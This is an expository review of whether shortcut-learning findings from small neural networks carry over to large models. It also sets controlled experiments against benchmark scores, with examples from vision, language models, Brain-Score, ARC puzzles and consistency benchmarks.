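An effect found in small models often reappears in larger ones, but its strength can change with size, and some details can reverse. Larger models resist some misleading cues better than smaller ones, but researchers have recently still found shortcuts in the most capable models. A small experiment is therefore better evidence of what can cause a shortcut than of how often a large model relies on one.

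### Internal and external validity

An experiment has internal validity if the condition the researchers changed caused the effect they observed. It has external validity if the effect also occurs elsewhere, for example in larger models or with natural data. Kayhan and van Gemert's experiment with coloured blocks has high internal validity, because their networks differed only in how they treated the edges of the picture. The experiment doesn't measure how much the edges matter in a large network trained on photographs.

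*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) applies this distinction to small models that stand in for large ones. More experiments on small models can make a causal conclusion about those models more certain, but only larger runs can show whether it extends to large models. Extrapolating from small models sometimes works very well. In one case, researchers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But they predicted only performance, and two models that perform equally well may follow different rules.

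### Effects that seldom appear in practice

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that there is little evidence that many famous puzzles of deep learning occur in real applications. One is grokking, in which a network gets all its training examples right early but does well on new examples only much later. Grokking typically occurs with small sets of algorithmic problems, and attempts to observe it in realistic conditions have failed. Another is double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets larger. Double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because standard training methods prevent it.

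Jeffares and van der Schaar also warn against explanations that account only for the effect they were designed to explain. As a deliberately absurd example, they count the prime numbers among a network's rounded weights and show that the count tracks test performance in both grokking and double descent, though there is no reason to expect it to predict anything else. They recommend that researchers catalogue the conditions in which an effect occurs, ask what use an explanation would have beyond that effect, and compare rival explanations directly. They also call for researchers to register predictions in advance, publish negative results and repeat one another's experiments.

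Shortcuts do occur in practice, as the pneumonia classifier shows. The criticism applies better to some of the experiments used to study them. For instance, a rule for how small networks label strings of brackets may not hold for other tasks or larger networks.

### Looking for the same mechanism in larger models

Jeffares and van der Schaar consider artificial settings useful for testing broad theories and do not want researchers to abandon them. A small experiment can establish that a mechanism exists, and researchers can then look for signs of it in large models.

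*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied habits that language models pick up by accident during fine-tuning. The training data for Tülu 3, an open model, included about 250 questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, paired with answers that rejected the premise. The model learned to reject true premises too, for example denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The false-premise examples were a cause of this habit, because models made the mistake less often when trained with fewer of them or with added questions that had true premises and correct answers.

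Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all fine-tuned on the same data. Murray and colleagues measured three other accidental habits in them, including a tendency to give short answers in Malay. All three versions had these habits, the smallest most consistently. Commercial models made similar mistakes. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's answer to "Is 5+8=13?" was that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The researchers could not examine or change these commercial models' training data, so they could not confirm that the mistakes had the same kind of cause.

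### One experiment at several sizes

In the clearest test of size, researchers repeat the same change to the training data in models of different sizes. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, invented eight things with names such as "ruper" and arranged them in a family tree. Things on the same branch shared more properties. The researchers mixed sentences about these properties into ordinary pretraining text, where they made up about 2% to 4% of the total. They also taught the models an extra property, P, for only one member of a pair, and tested whether the models expected the other member to have it:

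advantage = log *p*(P | other member) − average of log *p*(C | other member)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to a property, and C are properties of things on other branches. An advantage above zero means that the model extends P to the closest relative more readily than it extends C. The advantage disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the text, which is good evidence that those properties had caused it.

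Sobotka and colleagues tried this with models from 70 million to 7 billion weights, in two model families. Within each family, the advantage was smaller in larger models. They suggest that large models can memorise the separate facts quickly and so have less need to learn the categories. They confirmed that larger models memorised the facts faster. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks memorised more.

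By contrast, more pretraining on unrelated text generally strengthened the advantage. The leading models have both more weights and more pretraining than small ones, so the experiment doesn't predict what they would do. It also gave every model the same amount of new data, and a large model might generalise better if it saw more categories.

Other experiments show different ways in which size matters:

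- A small model may be unable to do the task at all. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) made the same changes to the pretraining of models with 179 million to 2.7 billion weights. Many effects were detectable in the smaller models and grew with size, but the ability to reason about mathematics appeared only at 546 million weights and above.
- The general effect may carry over while the details reverse. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), models that had learned several ways of writing solutions settled on one during reinforcement learning. A model with 150 million weights settled on computer code, but one with a billion weights, pretrained on the same data, came to favour ordinary language.
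- The effect may carry over but at a different threshold. The larger of Raventós and colleagues' two transformers, for example, needed about eight times as many tasks to generalise.

Researchers disagree about what can be learned from small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that small models are much more sensitive than large ones to training settings such as the size of the weight updates, so poorly chosen settings can make a result seem not to carry over when it does. According to the paper, small models are useful for comparing model designs but not yet for comparing training data. That would be a problem for small-scale research on shortcuts, which mostly varies the data.

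*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found more encouraging results when estimating how individual training pictures affect a large network's answers. Estimates from networks up to 1,000 times smaller were nearly as good as those from the large network. On ImageNet, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.21 using the large network and 0.19 using a smaller one. Both correlations are low, so even the large network's estimates predicted its answers poorly.

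### Do larger models take fewer shortcuts?

Some comparisons suggest that results from small experiments do hold for large models. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger versions of CLIP, the model trained with captions, were consistently better at distinguishing pictures of an object from pictures that contained only misleading cues. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reports that more accurate ImageNet networks were generally less vulnerable to such cues. Pretraining on more pictures also helped, but the networks lost part of this benefit during fine-tuning.

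In other experiments, the effect of model size depended on the model family or the type of error. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) tested models on software diagrams that contradicted their prior knowledge. On one set of diagrams, larger Qwen3 models did better than smaller ones, while larger InternVL3.5 models did worse. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), larger language models were much better at recovering from an arithmetic error inserted into their reasoning, but size made almost no difference when the inserted step was merely unnecessary.

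Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DecoyCount*, tested scale and shortcuts together. They collected 1,586 pictures in which something suggests a wrong count, such as six bottles in a package printed with the number 24. Each model answered once without help and once with a hint, such as to ignore numbers written in the image. The hint never gave the answer. The last column, calculated from the published scores, divides the first score by the second:

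| Model | Without hint | With hint | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion weights | 14.1% | 22.9% | 9 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | 19.4% | 32.7% | 13 | 0.59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.1% | 65.2% | 22 | 0.66 |

Without the hint, 40% of GPT-6 Astra's answers were wrong counts that the researchers had predicted. With the hint, 17% were. A model this capable could therefore often count correctly but did not do so unless prompted.

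Zhang and colleagues conclude that scale widens the gap, but the gap could widen even if larger models took the shortcut no more often. If models of every size counted in the intended way on 60% of the pictures, and larger models simply made fewer mistakes when they did so, the gap would still grow with size. The nearly constant ratio for the two Qwen models fits this explanation. Scale did not remove the problem, but there is less reason to think that it made the problem worse. The scores are also weak evidence about ordinary pictures, because the researchers kept only pictures that three leading models had all counted wrongly.

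Comparing models within a family does not always isolate the effect of size either. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models on 29,386 questions about images. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons on particular types of question, the smaller model did better by their criterion. For example, the version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion weights solved 84% of jigsaw questions, while one with 30 billion solved 60%. But the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its weights at a time, and models in the same family may also differ in their training data and in how they process images. The test also does not show whether a shortcut caused the errors.

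### Does a measured bias predict anything else?

A result should hold across different tests as well as different models. Geirhos and colleagues had argued that a stronger shape bias makes networks more robust. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) checked this with 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. They measured each network's shape bias and its use of coarse and fine detail, then tested it on ordinary photographs, corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions, and images with tiny changes designed to fool it.

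No single bias predicted performance on all four. Networks with a stronger shape bias did worse on ordinary photographs. Among networks not specially trained to resist designed changes, shape bias was only moderately related to performance on drawings and similar pictures. Networks that could use fine detail tended to do better on everything except the designed changes. More data did not necessarily change shape bias. A ResNet-50 trained with 100 million additional images scored 0.21, the same as the standard version.

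The study is correlational, and it measures shape bias with the ratio that Kim and colleagues criticise for hiding how well a network uses either cue. It still shows that researchers cannot assume that a network that scores well on one conflict test will cope better with new conditions in general.

### Are larger vision networks becoming less like people?

Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, argue that the visual strategies of networks and people differ more as networks become larger and more accurate. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, give more detailed evidence. Researchers can use a network's internal activity to predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to the same pictures. These predictions improved with ImageNet accuracy up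 to about 70%, and then got worse.

Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of pictures that mattered for recognising an object, and compared these with maps of the parts the networks used. Agreement again rose with accuracy at first, but fell among the most accurate networks, some of which relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

These comparisons involve hundreds of networks that differ in many ways, so they do not show that size caused the decline. In the more accurate group, the number of weights did not explain how well a network predicted the neurons. The networks' maps also come from explanation methods, which Clark and colleagues found could highlight a watermark whether or not a network used it. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) makes a similar argument but acknowledges that scale has made networks behave more like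 people in some psychological tests.

The best causal evidence in this work is that training networks to match the human maps also made them better at predicting the neurons. Accurate networks can therefore learn more human-like strategies, although ordinary training does not reliably teach them. A strategy that differs from a human one may still work when conditions change, so it is not necessarily a shortcut.

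### What a frozen probe leaves out

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers often freeze it and train a new classifier, called a probe, on its internal activity. This can also show how easily the probe learns a shortcut from the model's existing representations. Park and colleagues trained probes on pictures whose textures were an unreliable guide to the object. The easier it was to read an object's shape from a network's activity, the better the probe did on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted.

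A probe cannot show what the model itself would have learned from the altered data, because the model's weights never change. In Park and colleagues' experiments, networks trained from scratch followed the texture much more often than probes did. Sobotka and colleagues' models also changed internally with further training, which a probe of the original model would have missed. Before this training, the researchers could not recover the family tree from the models' activity, but afterwards they recovered it perfectly from a model with a billion weights. When they stopped including the invented facts, the model gradually lost its tendency to generalise along the tree.

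### Making a small result more likely to carry over

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) notes that relatively few studies have tested when conclusions from small models hold for large ones, and that training settings chosen for small models often work poorly for large ones. Researchers should therefore tune the settings separately for each model size, and check that the smallest model can learn the intended rule when no shortcut is available. Otherwise, they may mistake a badly trained model for a biased one.

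Researchers should also vary model size and the amount of pretraining separately, with several seeds for each combination. Before training the largest model, they can write down their predictions for it. A prediction about the direction of an effect, such as that counterexamples will reduce shortcut use, is more likely to hold than one about the exact number of counterexamples needed.

The most convincing check is to repeat the intervention on the large model, for example by fine-tuning it with and without the examples that taught the small model a shortcut. If only the model's developer can do that, outsiders can still test whether the large model makes the same mistake on the same kind of input, which is stronger evidence than finding that it also makes mistakes.

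## Are controlled experiments better evidence than benchmark scores?

Controlled experiments are better evidence about why a system gives its answers, but benchmark scores are more useful for finding out which of several systems does a particular job best. A benchmark is a fixed, shared test that researchers use to compare systems. Critics say that competition for high scores has crowded out research into why systems behave as they do. Defenders reply that this competition has driven most of the progress in machine learning, and that an effect found in a controlled experiment may matter little in realistic conditions. Some recent benchmarks include controlled variations, which partly addresses the critics' concern.

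### Which method wins, and why

The argument for controlled experiments over benchmark scores is older than today's neural networks. In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) complained that researchers raced each new search algorithm against others on a standard set of problems and published it if it won. But competing algorithms differ in many ways at once, so the result doesn't show which difference helped. Hooker compared this to basing structural engineering entirely on contests between finished bridges.

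A controlled experiment changes one part of a system at a time. For example, a common algorithm checks whether a list of logical statements can all be true together. It guesses that one variable is true, simplifies the remaining statements, and keeps guessing until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it goes back and tries the opposite guess. The order in which it picks variables seems to affect how long the search takes.

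Hooker and V. Vinay tested two explanations of what makes a good pick. The first was that it leaves a problem that probably has a solution, and the second was that it leaves a simpler problem. They modelled both mathematically and compared the predictions with the results of programs kept plain so that other refinements would not obscure the effect of the picks. The results refuted the first explanation and agreed with the second. Their programs were slower than the best available, so by the usual standards the study had achieved nothing.

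Hooker adds that standard problem sets favour established methods. Problems usually enter these sets because a published algorithm solved them well, so new methods with different strengths look poor. Hooker concludes that benchmarks are suited to developing finished products, while research needs controlled experiments.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) criticises papers that introduce several changes at once without testing which of them improved the score. It cites a study by Melis and colleagues of language models whose improvements researchers had attributed to new network designs. The published scores may all have been accurate, but the improvements came from more careful tuning of the training settings. With equal tuning, a standard LSTM, a design little changed since 1997, performed best.

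### Starting from a prediction

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes a procedure for avoiding such mistakes in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*. Researchers begin with an idea about how a system works, usually one drawn from a simplified setting. They then work out a "signature", a pattern that should appear in real networks if the idea is right, and design an experiment to look for it.

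For example, Soudry and colleagues proved a result about maximum margins in linear classifiers. If larger networks behave similarly, their margin should keep growing after they get all the training examples right. Lyu and Li looked for this growth in networks trained on digits and small photographs, and found it. Laboratories without much computing power can often run such experiments.

One objection is that researchers can tune a targeted experiment, perhaps without noticing, until it confirms the explanation they prefer, which is harder to do with a public benchmark. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that researchers can guard against such tuning by specifying the signature they expect and adding negative controls, which are conditions where it should not appear.

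A hypothetical study in the same paper shows how hard it is to choose a good control. Its hypothesis is that attention makes language models keep more closely to a prompt's topic as the prompt gets longer. The signature is that a model's text becomes more similar to the prompt as the prompt grows from 10 to 200 tokens. The negative control is a simple recurrent network, which has no attention and shows no such trend. But a longer prompt also contains more information about the topic, which would help any competent model keep to it. The recurrent network might fail to show the trend simply because it writes badly. A recurrent network that wrote as well as the other models would be a better control.

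### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has proposed a standard for judging whether a result supports a claim. In its weakest form, given in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition* (Mayo, 2026), data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding flaws in the claim, even if they existed. For example, a high score on the matched test in Kayhan and van Gemert's experiment was no evidence that a network compared the blocks' colours, because it could get the same answers by using their height.

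*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) examines the evidence for the claim that neural networks are the best models of human object recognition. Much of that evidence comes from what Bowers and colleagues call prediction-based experiments. These include benchmarks such as Brain-Score, which rates networks by how well they predict the brain activity and behaviour of monkeys and people. The test images vary in many ways, but the score averages over all of them, so it doesn't show which cues produced the good predictions. Bowers and colleagues borrow an example from Guest and Martin, who point out that a digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, though the two work quite differently.

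One common way to compare a network with a brain is to measure how much the network's activity differs between each pair of pictures, do the same for the brain, and correlate the two sets of differences. Suppose a monkey's brain responses differ by 1 unit between cats and dogs, 4 between cats and cars, and 5 between dogs and cars. Now add a small patch to each picture, at position 0 for dogs, 1 for cats and 5 for cars. A network that responds only to the patch's position can produce the same differences. Its correlation with the brain would be perfect, even though it ignores the animals and the cars.

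Dujmović and colleagues found a real case of this using recordings from macaques. For some arrangements of the patches, networks trained on pictures with patches matched the recordings as closely as networks trained on ImageNet and ordinary photographs did. Brain-Score results alone therefore can't show whether the leading networks rely on such confounds.

The rankings can also depend heavily on the dataset. Bowers and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.42 between Brain-Score's two tests for the first visual area of the brain. One network ranked in the top ten on one test, with a score of 0.783, and outside the top 110 on the other, with a score of 0.245.

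In a comment on Mayo's article, Bowers describes a similar dispute about Centaur, a model that predicted people's behaviour better than existing psychological models did in 159 of 160 experiments. Bowers and colleagues altered the materials and found that Centaur could often recall 256 digits correctly, while people manage about seven. According to Bowers, the journal *Nature* declined to publish the criticism, partly because Centaur's creators had acknowledged that it was not a theory. That defence is fair if people use Centaur only to predict the results of ordinary experiments, but not if they use it to explain human memory, because limited capacity is one of the basic facts to explain.

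Bowers says that journals and conferences often reject studies that find differences between networks and people unless the researchers also offer a solution. If so, the published record will make networks seem more like people than they are.

### Infants, puppets and a bouncing circle

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a NeurIPS 2025 keynote, Melanie Mitchell recommends that AI researchers learn from the study of animals and babies. Researchers in those fields cannot ask their subjects for explanations, so they have long had to design controls that test whether a subject is using a simpler strategy, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans.

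The essay's main example is a dispute over whether infants prefer helpful behaviour. In a 2007 study, infants watched a puppet show in which a wooden circle with eyes tried and failed to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in the other a square pushed it down. Afterwards, the infants nearly always reached for the helper. The study also included controls for other explanations, such as a preference for upward movement.

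In 2012, Scarf and colleagues noticed that the circle had bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, but not in the other scene. They repeated the show with the bounce in different places. The infants tended to choose the puppet from the scene with the bounce, and when the circle bounced in both scenes, they chose each puppet about half the time. J. K. Hamlin, who led the original study, replied in 2015 that small differences in the new scenes might have hidden what the circle was trying to do. In 2024, researchers at 37 laboratories reported that they had repeated the original study with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

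Mitchell argues that AI research needs more of this back-and-forth, in which rivals devise controls for one another's explanations. The dispute about texture bias is one example from machine learning, where later studies corrected both the original images and the measure. The puppet dispute also shows the limits of controlled experiments, since the original researchers used several controls and still missed the bounce. The strongest evidence so far came from running the same procedure in 37 laboratories, and benchmarks also provide shared procedures.

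### Right answers from unintended rules

A test has construct validity if it measures the general ability it is supposed to measure. An arithmetic test has little construct validity for a student who has memorised the answers. Mitchell argues that many AI benchmarks lack construct validity, because systems can score highly by using shortcuts or by having seen the questions in training.

The essay illustrates this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An early version of OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on one set of 100 puzzles.

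ConceptARC is an easier collection of 480 tasks, arranged as variations on simple concepts such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives scores of 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Mitchell's group gave ConceptARC to people and to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers asked for the rule as well as the finished grid, and judged the rules by hand. When the grid was correct, the models gave the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%.

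In one task, the intended rule depended on whether shapes were horizontal or vertical. The models received the grids as numbers that stood for colours. Gemini's rule used the values of these numbers, which were meant to be arbitrary. The rule fitted the examples, but Gemini's grid was wrong. o3's rule ignored orientation and did not fit the examples, but happened to give the right grid.

These results rely on the models' written explanations of their answers, which may not describe how the models reached them. Mitchell replies that the rules almost always matched the grids the models had produced, whether right or wrong. That is some evidence that the models used those rules, but two different rules can produce the same grid. A conflict test would be stronger evidence. For example, researchers could change which number stands for which colour. A model that uses the intended rule should give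 the same coloured grid as before, while one that uses the numbers themselves should often give a different one.

Scores can also understate a system's ability. When the models received ConceptARC tasks as pictures, they did much worse, but sometimes they gave the intended rule and failed to apply it because they had misread the size of the grid. Psychologists call this a difference between competence, the underlying ability, and performance on a particular test.

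Newer models have since largely solved the ARC puzzles of 2025. This shows that AI systems can produce the right grids, which many people had doubted, but not which rules they use, because the 30% of unintended rules came from correct answers. However, a model that solves nearly every variation of a concept is less likely to be using such rules, since a rule that works by luck on one grid will often fail on another. The 70% figure describes three models from 2025, so it cannot show whether newer ones have the same weakness.

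### The case for benchmarks

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks but argues that they have worked, calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". For nearly a decade, competition on ImageNet reliably led to better image classifiers. This happened even though anyone could download benchmark test sets and use them repeatedly, while according to statistical theory researchers should keep test data locked away.

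Hardt's explanation is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though scores do not. Popular networks rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. Researchers built ImageNot from noisy web data to match ImageNet in size but differ from it as much as possible in every other way. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the order was the same. Few controlled experiments on shortcuts have passed such a demanding check.

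A stable ranking shows which designs learn best from many kinds of data, but not what they learn, because every design could take the same shortcut without changing the order. The order can also change when the link between cues and answers breaks, as the order of Kayhan and van Gemert's two networks did.

Hardt also explains why benchmarks work less well for language models. These models learn from huge collections of web text, so some have trained more than others on tasks like those in a test. Hardt suggests training every model on the same task data before testing it. This is an experimental control because it makes the models' preparation more equal.

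Another difficulty arises when benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose that a benchmark ranks models by their average position on three tasks. Model A beats model B on two of them:

| Models in the comparison | Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| A and B | B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A, B, C and D | A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
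| A, B, C and D | B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

Models C and D are weaker overall, but both beat A on the third task. Adding them puts B in the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way.

In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues respond to Bowers and colleagues' criticism of Brain-Score by arguing that researchers don't have to choose between benchmarks and controlled experiments. A controlled experiment answers a specific question, but researchers' theories influence which question they ask, and a simplified task may leave out what makes real vision difficult. Benchmarks based on natural images cover more of that difficulty but may not distinguish between explanations. Golan and colleagues want models that can account for both kinds of data. They add that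 the field does respond to its failures, since the discovery of texture bias led researchers to develop new training methods.

DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, defend public benchmarks more strongly. They object that the critics avoid shared platforms, study one phenomenon at a time and offer no better model of vision. They plan to add new comparisons with people and brains to Brain-Score.

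Bowers and colleagues asked researchers to judge models by how well the models explain the results of controlled experiments. In their reply to the commentaries, they say they never proposed abandoning neural networks or public tests, and are building an open collection of controlled tests called MindSet. They also point out that texture bias is an odd example to use in defence of uncontrolled experiments, because researchers discovered it through a controlled one. They argue that if Brain-Score adds controlled studies, it should report the effect of each change instead of ranking models by overall accuracy.

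This last point is persuasive, because an average can hide the effect an experiment was designed to reveal. A network that recognises 90% of photographs and 30% of line drawings has the same average as one that recognises 60% of both. But DiCarlo and colleagues are right that separate studies make it hard to notice when a change that fixes one problem causes another. A shared set of tests that reports each effect separately would address both concerns.

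### Controlled variation inside a benchmark

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether models can solve simple problems consistently. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that need the same reasoning but differ in details such as names, clause order or picture layout. One question asks how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

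The researchers gave each prompt to each model six times. They calculated the probability that four tries, picked at random from the six, would all be correct. If a model is right five times out of six, only five of the 15 possible groups of four avoid the error, so this probability is one third. Multiplying the probabilities for the four prompts in a family gives the probability that all 16 answers are correct.

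| Model | One try at one prompt | All 16 tries at a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 tries at a prompt had to be right. Some drop is expected, because a model that failed 3% of its tries at random would get all 16 right on only 61% of prompts. The best models did much better than that because their errors clustered on particular prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong every time, and half from prompts that it got right only sometimes.

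Different models also tended to fail on the same variant within a family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant. The 18 models failed it in 78 of 108 tries, but failed the other three variants only 11 times in total. Something about that variant must have misled the models or made the problem harder. If the variants differ in several ways, the benchmark cannot show what it was. Researchers could find out by starting with an easy variant and changing one detail at a time until the models fail.

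In a controlled experiment within the study, Kelly and colleagues gave the same models the same prompts but varied how much the models reasoned before answering. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its consistency score for mathematics and following procedures fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score for vision fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. More reasoning therefore helps this model much more with mathematics and procedures than with vision, which neither score alone would have shown.

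The results do not mean that the best models are less reliable than people. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, which is lower than the leading models' scores, but nobody tested how consistent people were across repeated tries and variants. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their development models had failed, so the error rates should be higher than on ordinary simple questions.

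### Choosing a method to fit the question

Suppose a hospital must choose between two pneumonia classifiers like the one that learned to recognise hospitals from a metal token on the scans. Testing both on a large, random sample of the hospital's recent scans would show which one currently makes fewer errors there. A controlled experiment with a few altered scans would be a poor substitute, because it would not show how common each kind of error is in practice.

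The same test cannot show whether the classifier will keep working if the hospital changes its tokens. Researchers could check this by swapping or removing the tokens and leaving the rest of each scan alone. If the classifier's answers changed, they would know that it relied on the tokens, even if its score on ordinary scans was excellent.

The developers could not learn from either test how the classifier came to rely on the token. To find out, they would have to train new classifiers on data in which the token was less closely tied to the diagnosis, with several seeds for each version. After finding a remedy, they would need to test it on ordinary scans again, because a classifier that ignores the token might still miss more cases of pneumonia than the original.
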